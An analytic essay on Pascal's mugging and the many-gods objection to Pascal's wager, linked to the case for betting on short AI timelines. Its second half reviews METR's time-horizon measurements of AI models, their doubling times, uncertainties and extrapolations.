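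The mugger responds by introducing his boss, who tells Pascal that whenever the mugger promises *x* days, 2ˣ others like him are silently promising the same. Because 2ˣ grows much faster than Pascal's probability shrinks, the expected reward now has no upper limit. Pascal can choose a probability that falls even faster, but he admits that his only reason for doing so is to keep his wallet.

Hiller and Hasan's own solution, the "many muggers" response, keeps expected value unchanged and pairs each far-fetched outcome of paying with an equal outcome of refusing. For example, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over, or in Pascal's sink if he keeps it. The mugger tricks Pascal by mentioning only one outcome of a pair.

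The mugger then points out that any ordinary danger can be divided into possibilities as improbable as his promise. For example, he might be about to knock Pascal out, and the blow could land at any of countless instants a quadrillionth of a second apart. He asks why Pascal, if he may ignore the offer, shouldn't also ignore each of these possibilities and stay where he is.

Pascal takes several quick steps back, which makes a blow less likely at each of those instants and makes no matching set of blows more likely. The threatened blow therefore meets the condition in Greaves's footnote, as do the emissions from a needless car journey.

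The mugger can claim to meet it too, since he has given his word. Hiller and Hasan replied that his request for a wallet counts against him. Suppose, for illustration, that Pascal starts with a credence of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has the powers, and that someone without them is a thousand times more likely to ask for a wallet in an alley than someone with them. Bayes' rule then lowers his credence to about one in 10 quintillion.

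That makes the mugger less believable, but it does not make his promise and its reverse equally likely. Pascal also has to consider what the mugger would do if he had the powers. If the mugger would be even slightly more likely to reward payment than refusal, his promise is more likely to be true than its reverse.

Hiller and Hasan also say that bliss from paying is no more likely than bliss from refusing, which is a better answer to this than exact equality. That is enough to justify refusing, because Pascal then keeps his money. The claim is plausible, since the request for money is a reason to doubt the mugger but not to doubt some silent being who would reward Pascal for refusing. The balance might even favour refusal.

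### The remainder

The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had already argued that the probabilities might not cancel exactly. In the post, a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger again.

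Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis less probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it. A very short program can specify a number of victims as large as 3^^^^3, so the threat is not nearly improbable enough to offset that number.

He thinks the many-gods objection easily answers Pascal's original wager, because infinite prizes are all the same size and people can simply say that they cancel. An AI that calculated every probability could not just assume that they cancel. Unless the calculations came out exactly equal, tiny differences would determine its decision.

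One commenter under the post suggests that typing "QWERTYUIOP" is as likely to save the universe as to destroy it. Another replies that these are different scenarios, and asks what would happen if an AI worked out their probabilities without any bias towards making them match. Even a tiny difference could matter, because the formula for reversed stories multiplies *r* − *s* by V. If the difference is one in 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ lives are at stake, the product is ten billion lives.

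Hiller and Hasan concede that some of the paired possibilities may be more likely than their partners "in some objective sense", but argue that Pascal, from his own position, has no reason to give one set a greater total expected value than the other.

That is a reasonable answer for Pascal, who cannot calculate the difference. He may be sure that one side is slightly ahead and have no idea which. If he thinks each side is equally likely to be ahead, and expects a lead of the same size either way, the difference averages out to zero. But this applies the Principle of Indifference again, now to the difference, and it is open to the same doubts as before. It does not help Yudkowsky's AI, which has worked out which side is ahead.

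In *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sanjay proposes ignoring an argument for an act if it supports an incompatible act equally well. By this test, Pascal can ignore the mugger's argument, because he can imagine an "anti-mugger" who rewards refusal. Even in Pascal's case, this answer works only as long as he has no reason to favour one side.

A commenter objects that the mugger has spoken and the anti-mugger has not. Some philosophers regard testimony as a basic source of evidence, and even someone who thinks this view is almost certainly wrong should not be completely sure of that. The mugger's claim is therefore slightly more probable than the anti-mugger's, which is enough if the stakes are large.

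Sanjay replies that he can make up for the edge by inventing a bigger reward for the anti-mugger. Another reply points out that this would undermine every decision. Anyone thinking of giving money to an animal charity, for example, can imagine a demon who will torture everybody on Earth if they do. This objection is right. If critics of a wager can choose the stakes of the mirror hypothesis freely, they can cancel the case for anything in the same way, so cancelling the case for the wager reveals no fault particular to it.

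The economist Robin Hanson has suggested making the probability fall as the stakes rise, because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. Yudkowsky discusses this in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). In a simple version, the credence that someone can save N lives starts at *c*/N, where *c* is a constant. If evidence then multiplies that credence by L, the expected number of lives saved is N × (*c*/N) × L = *c*L. This doesn't depend on N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, and his offer matters only in proportion to the strength of the evidence for it.

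Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette of himself appear in the sky. Someone whose credence in the offer began below one in a googolplex should still be sure that it is bogus. Oddly, with Hanson's adjustment, the silhouette could nevertheless give that person a reason to pay.

### Which acts have to be symmetric

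Sanjay gives another example in which the danger is probable. In an imaginary country, Cassie has made a hundred specific predictions, all correct. She now predicts that the country will probably explode. The inhabitants can prevent this if they all stamp the correct foot at the same moment, but nobody knows which foot that is, and stamping the wrong one will destroy the country at once. Sanjay concludes that people should ignore a campaign to stamp the left foot, since it is as likely to cause disaster as to prevent it, although it might be worth asking Cassie for more information.

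A commenter takes "probably" to mean a chance of 70% to 90% and points out that stamping the left foot would cut that chance to 50%. The evidence supports stamping the left foot and the right foot equally, but the citizens can also stand still, which is worse than stamping either foot. To show that nothing favours an act, the critic has to compare it with what people would otherwise do.

Sanjay applies the same test to AI. He suggests that if human-level AI were very far off, safety research done now might be as likely to do harm as good. The research could do harm by speeding up AI development, for example, or by sending a young field in the wrong direction. A commenter replies that people who try to increase something are generally more likely to increase it than to reduce it. This is weak evidence about any particular project, but enough to break an exact tie.

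Even if AI were equally likely to arrive early or late, the wagers on short and long timelines would not cancel. With the illustrative payoffs used above, the break-even credence in short timelines is 40%, so at 50% the short-timelines strategy has an expected value of 6.5 units and its rival 5.5. A critic who says the wagers cancel because nobody has any idea when AI will arrive also has to show that the short-timelines strategy gains as much over its rival if AI arrives early as the rival gains over it if AI arrives late.

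Yudkowsky's remainder matters much less here than in the mugging, because a tiny difference in probability could change the choice only if the two strategies were already almost equally good. The equal credences themselves are harder to justify, because "soon" and "late" are not reversed versions of the same story. Moving the boundary between them from three years to ten changes what each one includes, so ignorance about the date cannot justify giving each a probability of one half wherever the boundary falls.

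## Testimony, tradition and simplicity as evidence about gods

Two of the three gods in the many-gods table have testimony in their favour. Christians have the New Testament, which reports the sayings and miracles of Jesus, and Muslims have the Qur'an. The third god, who saves only sceptics, has no scripture or other testimony. This looks like the asymmetry a defender of Pascal needs.

The strength of the testimony depends on its likelihood ratio, and so on how likely people were to write these books even if the god in question did not exist. The mugger's promise was poor evidence because a fraud had an obvious motive to make it. Duncan has other reasons for distrusting the New Testament. The Gospels contradict one another in places, and their writers were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events. The people who chose which texts to include rejected others, including alternative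 gospels, in a "human-all-too-human" process. Hume gave a general argument against believing reports of miracles, and other religions have their own scriptures and miracle stories. Without going into detail on these points, Duncan concludes that a reasonable person can regard scripture as, at best, extremely weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians.

Late and inconsistent reports may be only slightly more likely if the events happened than if they did not, but they are still evidence, however weak. By Duncan's own inequality, a slight advantage is enough to decide the wager when the reward is heaven. The scriptures of other religions don't remove that advantage, because the Qur'an, for example, supports a rival to the Christian god but not the god of the sceptics. Duncan accepts that the unbeliever needs something to set against scripture.

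### A living tradition

Some of Pascal's defenders would rather exclude the sceptics' god from the wager altogether. The philosopher Harmon Holcomb, whom Oppy quotes in *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, complains that critics invent gods whom neither believers nor unbelievers take seriously. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, turns this kind of complaint into a rule that a person may give a probability of zero to a theology that is merely logically possible and has no credible evidence behind it. The probability has to be zero because, with infinite prizes, no higher probability would be low enough to exclude the theology.

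Jordan compares this to the case of Jones, who can reasonably be certain she had parents even though it is logically possible that she had none. He admits that such certainty exposes her to a "Dutch book", a series of bets that each look fair but together leave her with a loss. He thinks the risk is worth taking because only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit her certainty.

In later work, Jordan favours keeping in the table those theologies that "enjoy the backing of a living tradition" (quoted in Pasternack 2012, *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager: A Decision Theoretic Response*). Generations of inquirers, whom Jordan regards as our "epistemic peers", have examined the old religions. A newly invented god has had no such scrutiny, so people may ignore it, just as they ignore the chance that a tossed coin will land on its edge. Jordan does not claim that this singles out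 Christianity. He defends an "ecumenical" wager for traditional theism over atheism, so he only needs to exclude the god of the sceptics.

Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, criticises Jordan's rule on epistemological and anthropological grounds. One of his objections, which Pasternack shares, is that the first people to join any religion had no tradition to rely on. By Jordan's standard, the first Christians and the first Muslims should have dismissed their new faiths as "maximally implausible". Later believers defer to a tradition that exists only because its founders broke the rule.

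Pasternack also doubts that our predecessors were our epistemic peers. Thomas Aquinas may have been as good a thinker as Isaac Newton, but Newton knew what Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo had discovered. Newton's first law, that a moving body keeps moving unless something acts on it, undermines Aquinas's argument that motion requires a First Mover. Learned people also believed for centuries that demons spread disease. So long acceptance by clever people is a poor guide to whether a claim is true, especially for someone who is not already religious.

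The variety of surviving religions is another reason for doubt. Survival is evidence of truth only if true doctrines survive more often than false ones. It cannot be true both that Christians alone go to heaven and that Muslims alone do, yet both doctrines have lasted for more than a thousand years, so at least one false doctrine has survived that long. Universalism, the doctrine that God saves everybody, has also survived. Pasternack notes that it had supporters in the early Church, such as Origen and Gregory of Nyssa, and again after the Reformation among groups such as the Quakers. If universalism is true, wagering for God brings no advantage in the afterlife.

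Jordan could defend a weaker rule. If heaven has a large finite value, we don't have to give the sceptics' god a probability of zero, only a slightly lower probability than a god whom people have sincerely worshipped. Leslie Stephen brought the sceptics' god into the debate as a reply to Pascal, and he could have done so just as easily whether or not it existed, so his essay is no evidence for or against it. The weaker rule therefore depends on how probable each god was before anyone looked at the evidence.

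### Simplicity

William Lycan and George Schlesinger, two philosophers who defend the wager, think some gods start out more probable than others. They compare rival gods to rival scientific theories. Many theories can fit the same observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger argue that the simplest god is an absolutely perfect one, because perfection already implies unlimited knowledge, power and goodness. Anyone who proposes a lesser god has to specify how much power it has and what it wants.

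In *Betting on God*, Armour-Garb (1999) argues that this attempt to borrow the methods of empirical science fails, although he thinks the many-gods problem has another solution. Saka rejects Schlesinger's appeal to simplicity for reasons similar to those he gives against Jordan.

Even if a perfect god is the simplest, the wager needs the further assumption that he saves believers and excludes others. "He saves only those who believe in him" is no simpler than "he saves only those who follow the evidence". Duncan similarly argues that the traditional arguments for God's existence, such as the argument from design, give no reason to think that God saves all theists and nobody else. Perfection may even count against the wager, since a perfect god is morally perfect, and Duncan doubts that such a god would exclude anyone for an honest belief.

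### Letting credences choose

Jackson and Rogers don't try to rule any religion out. They ask a person to say how probable each one is, and then calculate which offers the best bet. Their example is a man called Peter, who is choosing among eight simplified worldviews. The units in the table are amounts of happiness or suffering in each period of time:

| Worldview | Peter's credence | Reward for choosing it, if true | Penalty for not choosing it, if true | How long these last |
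|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 50% | 10 | 10 | 100 years |
| Universalism | 20% | 10 | 0 | for ever |
| Plato's afterlife | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10,000 years |
| Buddhism | 10% | 10 | 10 | 100 trillion years |
| Mormonism | 3% | 10 | 10 | for ever |
| Hinduism | 3% | 10 | 10 | for ever |
| Islam | 3% | 10 | 20 | for ever |
| Christianity | 1% | 10 | 20 | for ever |

Over the first hundred years, atheism has the highest expected value. After 10,000 years, Plato's afterlife and Buddhism are tied for the highest, and after 100 trillion years Buddhism alone has the highest. Over longer periods, the value of the temporary afterlives becomes negligible by comparison, and Islam has the highest expected value. Universalism doesn't affect the choice, despite Peter's 20% credence in it, because on that view he gets the same reward whatever he does.

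Peter's expected gain from choosing one of the everlasting religions is his credence in it multiplied by the sum of the reward it offers and the penalty he would avoid. Islam wins because choosing it gains him 0.03 × (10 + 20) = 0.9 units per period, compared with 0.03 × (10 + 10) = 0.6 each for Mormonism and Hinduism and 0.01 × (10 + 20) = 0.3 for Christianity. Christianity would overtake Islam only if Peter's credence in it rose above 3%.

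Jackson and Rogers treat the sceptics' reward in the same way. They borrow Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober's idea that undiscovered laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. They call this Atheism+, and accept that anyone with a high enough credence in it should remain an atheist. If its reward and penalty were the same as Islam's, Peter would need a credence in Atheism+ above 3%. Jackson and Rogers think that most people find some religion with an infinite afterlife more probable than Atheism+.

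Evidence matters in this version, but the result still depends heavily on Peter's numbers. He thinks Islam and Mormonism are equally probable, and Islam wins only because its hell is worse. A new sect that threatened 200 units of suffering per period would beat Islam even if Peter gave it a credence of only 0.5%, since 0.005 × (10 + 200) = 1.05. Jackson and Rogers acknowledge that if there were no limit to what a person could feel at one time, some "super-worldview" could win on a tiny credence. They assume that nobody can feel an infinite amount in a moment, but this doesn't rule out the new sect, because 200 units is finite. Peter needs a reason from outside the calculation to think that extravagant threats are less likely to be true.

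He also needs a reason for giving Christianity a probability of 1% and Atheism+ a lower one. According to Duncan, nobody has good grounds for thinking that a god who saves only Christians is more likely than a god who saves only sceptics.

### The modest objection

Duncan's "modest" many-gods objection is only that Pascal's defenders cannot show that the Christian-favouring god is more probable than the sceptics' god. He does not accept the stronger claim that the sceptics' god defeats the wager however improbable it is. Scripture gives the Christian-favouring god a slight advantage, but Duncan argues that moral considerations may cancel it.

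He first asks whether it is moral to save some people and exclude others because of what they believe. Even the worst person can do only finite harm, so it is hard to see how anyone could deserve infinite punishment, least of all for an honest belief. A god who annihilates unbelievers is less cruel, but still denies them an incomparable good for an arbitrary reason.

The philosopher Philip Quinn replied that no finite being can deserve an infinite reward either, so salvation is a gift, and those who don't receive it have no complaint. Duncan answers that a giver can still distribute gifts unjustly. In Duncan's example, a teacher hands out Halloween candy that none of her pupils deserve. She would do nothing wrong by giving candy to nobody, but if she gives it to everyone except a child whose red hair she dislikes, she treats that child unfairly.

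Duncan argues that a morally perfect god who saves only believers is a contradiction. His argument might contain a mistake, so he gives such gods a probability of "a small fraction of 1% at most" rather than zero. People can be unsure whether something is contradictory, just as they can be unsure of an unproved mathematical claim. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, could not have been false if it is true, but mathematicians have not proved it, so nobody should yet be completely certain of it.

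This counts against the sceptic-favouring god too, since that god also excludes people for their beliefs. But Duncan finds its policy less objectionable. Pascal's wager is addressed to people who lack sufficient evidence for God. For them, believing means going beyond the evidence, so a god who favours sceptics at least rewards the intellectual virtue of respecting it. Duncan doesn't think a perfect god would give people too little evidence for Christianity and then save only those who believed it anyway. Nor does he think a perfect god would give people too little evidence of his own existence and then save only those who took that lack of evidence seriously, but he finds this second idea "less preposterous".

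Duncan thinks that nobody could judge how this moral advantage weighs against scripture, for example whether the balance leaves the sceptic-favouring god 0.001% more probable than the Christian-favouring one, or less. An epistemically responsible person should therefore not rate either god as more probable than the other, so the wager recommends neither belief nor unbelief.

His appeal to precision is not entirely convincing, because tiny probabilities can be easy to rank. Someone with two tickets in a lottery of ten million is more likely to win than someone with one. Suppose that both gods start with a probability of one in a million, that scripture makes the Christian-favouring god three times as probable, and that the moral argument makes its rival twice as probable. The Christian-favouring god is then more probable, simply because three is more than two. The real case is hard because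 testimony and moral argument are such different kinds of evidence that nobody knows how to compare their strength. Duncan mentions this difficulty too, and it would remain even if both gods were quite likely.

### The believer's reply

A believer might say that salvation depends on forgiveness, and that nobody can ask forgiveness of a god they don't believe in. Duncan replies that remorse is what matters morally, and that wrongdoers should seek forgiveness from the people they have wronged. A god who disregarded remorse unless the wrongdoer also asked him for forgiveness would be either legalistic or narcissistic.

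Another suggestion, which seems less arbitrary, is a god who saves theists of every kind. Jackson and Rogers support it with an analogy in which a couple invite their two children to a wedding anniversary. One child brings a present that isn't quite what they wanted, and the other ignores the invitation and says that the parents don't exist. The child who came is surely the better one. But the analogy assumes that both children received a clear invitation, and Pascal's unbeliever doubts that he did. Duncan adds that this god loses much of the support of scripture, since scriptures usually describe a god who favours the people who believe in them. A believer can avoid Duncan's moral objection by giving up the idea that God is morally perfect, but this also loses scriptural support, because Christian scripture does not describe a flawed god.

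Jackson and Rogers also question whether excluding people is unjust. They quote the medieval Muslim thinker Al-Ghazālī, who compared a person careless of the afterlife to a man who wears no warm clothes in winter and trusts God to protect him from the cold. On this view, people bring hell on themselves rather than having God impose it on them. Jackson and Rogers claim only that such a defence might succeed. If it does, Duncan's limit of a fraction of 1% is too low. But someone who finds the defence plausible still has to decide whether belief or unbelief is the carelessness that leads to hell.

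The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig offers a reply that challenges the basis of Duncan's argument. He claims that nobody rejects Christ for lack of evidence, and that those who reject him love "darkness rather than light". If God has given everyone enough evidence, unbelief is not an intellectual virtue, and the sceptics' god loses its moral advantage. Duncan thinks Craig's claim is grossly unfair to unbelievers. He also points out that it doesn't help Pascal, whose wager is for people without enough evidence. In Duncan's view, the wager gives a significant probability to God saving only Christians, which makes sense only if there is good evidence for Christianity, but also assumes that there isn't.

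A person could take a position between Craig's and Duncan's. They might have a credence of 20% in Christianity, which is too low for belief but far higher than their credence in the sceptics' god. Even this may not be enough for the wager, because Duncan's limit applies only to a Christian god who excludes unbelievers, and most of that 20% could belong to versions of Christianity in which God saves good people of any belief. Evidence that Jesus rose from the dead would raise the probability of those versions too, so the wager also needs evidence about whom God excludes.

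### Pasternack's dilemma

Pasternack thinks that defenders who bring in outside evidence misunderstand what kind of argument the wager is. He describes it as a "decision under ignorance", in which a person knows which outcomes they prefer but not how probable those outcomes are, except that God's existence is not impossible. The wager is meant to persuade atheists and agnostics, who give little weight to tradition or doctrine, so defenders who use either to exclude rival gods won't persuade them. These defenders also concede that the wager can't answer the many-gods objection by itself. Without outside evidence, however, the rival gods seem to remain in the decision table.

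He tries to avoid the problem by finding reasons within wagering itself to exclude some gods. A trickster such as the Norse god Loki might reward one worshipper and damn another on a whim, so nobody can fill in the payoffs in his column of the table. Betting on universalism gains nothing, because if it is true, everyone is saved whether or not they bet on it. Nobody can sensibly bet on a god who distorts human reasoning, because the bettor would then have to distrust the reasoning that led to the bet.

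The hardest cases for Pasternack are invented gods with petty demands, such as one who saves only people who wear purple slippers indoors. If purple slippers really do have supreme value, human judgements of value are too unreliable to use in a wager. If the slippers are as trivial as they look, a universe in which salvation depends on them is unjust. Pasternack borrows from Immanuel Kant the idea that practical reasoning presupposes a universe in which happiness ultimately goes to those who deserve it, though he admits that other accounts of practical reasoning compete with Kant's.

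These constraints exclude many of the sillier gods, but the sceptic-favouring god seems to survive them. It follows a fixed rule, treats people differently according to what they choose, and does not interfere with their reasoning. If Duncan is right, it also rewards something of value. Pasternack argues that critics must check whether any god they invent passes his tests. He does not claim that only one god will. His demand is fair, but the most important rival can probably meet it.

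The dilemma applies to any wager that is supposed to work without evidence. If the opposite hypothesis has equal stakes, a defender of the wager needs some reason to think one hypothesis is more probable than the other, and people who disagree about the evidence may reach different conclusions.

Some defenders accept this. Jordan says that no argument persuades everyone, and that the wager is for people to whom theism is a "live hypothesis", one they could adopt without revising most of their other beliefs. That is a reasonable account of whom the wager will persuade, but the effort of revising one's beliefs is not evidence about God, and worldly effort counts for almost nothing beside heaven. Jordan also attributes to Pascal a two-step strategy, in which the wager first draws people towards theism and the rest of his case then leads them to Christianity. The sceptics' god cancels the first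 step unless some of the evidence comes before it.

Jackson and Rogers acknowledge that some people will say their version is no longer Pascal's wager, since Christianity does not win automatically. They aim to show that people have strong reason to pay attention to possible infinite rewards and punishments. A wager that depends partly on evidence is still a substantial argument. Someone who gives the Christian-favouring god a 2% chance and the sceptic-favouring god a 0.1% chance has a good reason to wager for God, even though the evidence falls far short of justifying belief in him. But the argument no longer applies to everyone who merely admits that God might exist.

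Cotton-Barratt's argument for wagering on short AI timelines depended on probabilities from the start, so defending it with evidence about AI progress does not turn it into a different argument.

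## Measured trends in AI capability

Duncan could not say whether scripture outweighed moral argument, because nobody knows how to put the two on one scale. AI progress can at least be measured in human working time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, finds out how long a task takes a skilled person and then tests whether AI models can complete it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

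### How METR builds a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR explains its current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR begins with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which range in length from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

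An AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

**p(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)**

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, an 80% chance for a 15-minute task and a 20% chance for a four-hour task.

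The 50% success rate is an average over different tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. Steady doubling then looks like a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

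### How fast the horizon has grown

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports doubling times for three periods. The last column converts them into annual growth.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

Growth in AI capability seems to have sped up, but the measured size of the change depends partly on the tasks used. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 108.9 days to 88.6, although the models had not changed. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

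An extra minute of human time may not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

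The leading models crossed this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. But growth did not slow afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The increase from 40 minutes to 12 hours is 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or about one every three and a half months.

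The 12 hours is uncertain, however. Until March 2026, METR's method included a statistical penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains that removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, or a month's progress at the fastest rate in the table. The same post shows how Opus 4.6's corrected horizon would change under other choices:

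| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Using only private tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, crediting the model with more successes shortens its horizon, which is counterintuitive. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Without the failures, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

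The adjustment for errors is necessary because the longest estimates in any noisy set of task lengths are likely to be too high. Using only private tasks removes some public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, so the high scores may be genuine. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these adjustments.

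Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The upper limit is so high because METR had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In a January note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the measure's main authors had already complained that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

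On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

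### A second series

METR's results come from one set of tasks, whereas Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that scores on the index have risen steadily for years. Among the models that METR tested, a gain of about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The steady rise in scores is therefore consistent with METR's finding that the time horizon doubles steadily.

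The index partly protects against the quirks of METR's tasks, but it is not fully independent evidence. It ranks many of the same models, and benchmarks in general tend to use problems that a program can mark. The rate of five points per doubling also comes from models within METR's range. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the same rate holds beyond the range METR's 2026 tasks could measure.

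Todd used Anthropic's own version of the index, which is also the basis of a recent claim that progress is accelerating. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that they estimated the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They concluded that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, extrapolating from past models' scores could underestimate future progress.

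Outsiders can do little to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. Without the data, readers have to rely on METR's testimony, which deserves more weight than a company's praise of its own products, although METR works at Anthropic only with the company's permission.

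### Extrapolating to a month of work

The usual milestone for extrapolation is a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching it from 12 hours takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, or 337 days at 88.6 days per doubling and 747 days at 196.5. Counting from early February 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in January 2027 at the faster rate and in February 2028 at the slower one.

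The starting point matters too. The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of Opus 4.6's confidence interval:

| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 130.8 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 196.5 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |

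The dates in the last column have already passed, and METR could not have noticed at the time, because it had no tasks longer than 30 hours. The lower limit of the interval, 5.3 hours, is more useful for a cautious planner. Even if the horizon starts there and grows at the slowest rate, it reaches a work-month before the end of 2028.

The projected dates are now earlier than when METR first made this calculation in March 2025. METR then expected a work-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. Even at the slowest rate, the date in the middle column is before that range, because the following year's models were better than the original trend line implied.

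### A likelihood ratio from the trend

One hypothesis is that the horizon doubles every four months, and another is that it doubles every seven. The leading model of February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks. A year later, the leading horizon would be 8 hours at the four-month rate, after three doublings, and 3.3 hours at the seven-month rate, after 1.7 doublings.

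METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours, which is 3.6 doublings from about one hour. Doubling every four months would have produced 0.6 fewer doublings, and doubling every seven months would have produced 1.9 fewer.

If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling, about two-thirds of results fall between half and twice the expected value, and the likelihood of missing by *d* doublings is proportional to e^(−*d*²/2). This gives 0.84 for the four-month rate and 0.17 for the seven-month rate. The assumed standard deviation is close to what METR's confidence intervals for the two models imply (32 to 106 minutes for the first and 5.3 to 66 hours for the second).

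**Likelihood ratio = 0.84 / 0.17 ≈ 5**

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in February 2025 should now put the faster one at about 83%.

This ratio depends heavily on the 12-hour figure. With METR's figure for private tasks alone, 7 hours 11 minutes, it falls to 1.9. Also adjusting the task lengths for errors gives a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes and a ratio of only 1.1, so the year's progress is barely evidence for one rate over the other. METR found that neither change made much difference to earlier models' horizons, so the starting point of about an hour needs no adjustment.

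The calculation also overstates the evidence for the faster rate, because people settled on that rate after seeing much of the data. An Infobae article in March 2025 had already mentioned that the horizon doubled about every three months in 2024, but most people took seven months as the standard rate, and the estimates close to four months came later. In August, halfway through the year that the calculation treats as a test, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. If the models of 2025 had improved more slowly, people would have compared seven months with some other rate that also fitted the data well.

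A fairer test uses only what happened after METR published its faster doubling times in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over that period, the four-month rate implies a rise to 7.7 hours and the seven-month rate a rise to 6.4. Both are well below the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6, and with the same error of one doubling the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. The measure is too noisy to tell the rates apart over two and a half months. Cotra nevertheless decided that her January forecast of about 24 hours by the end of the year had been much too conservative.

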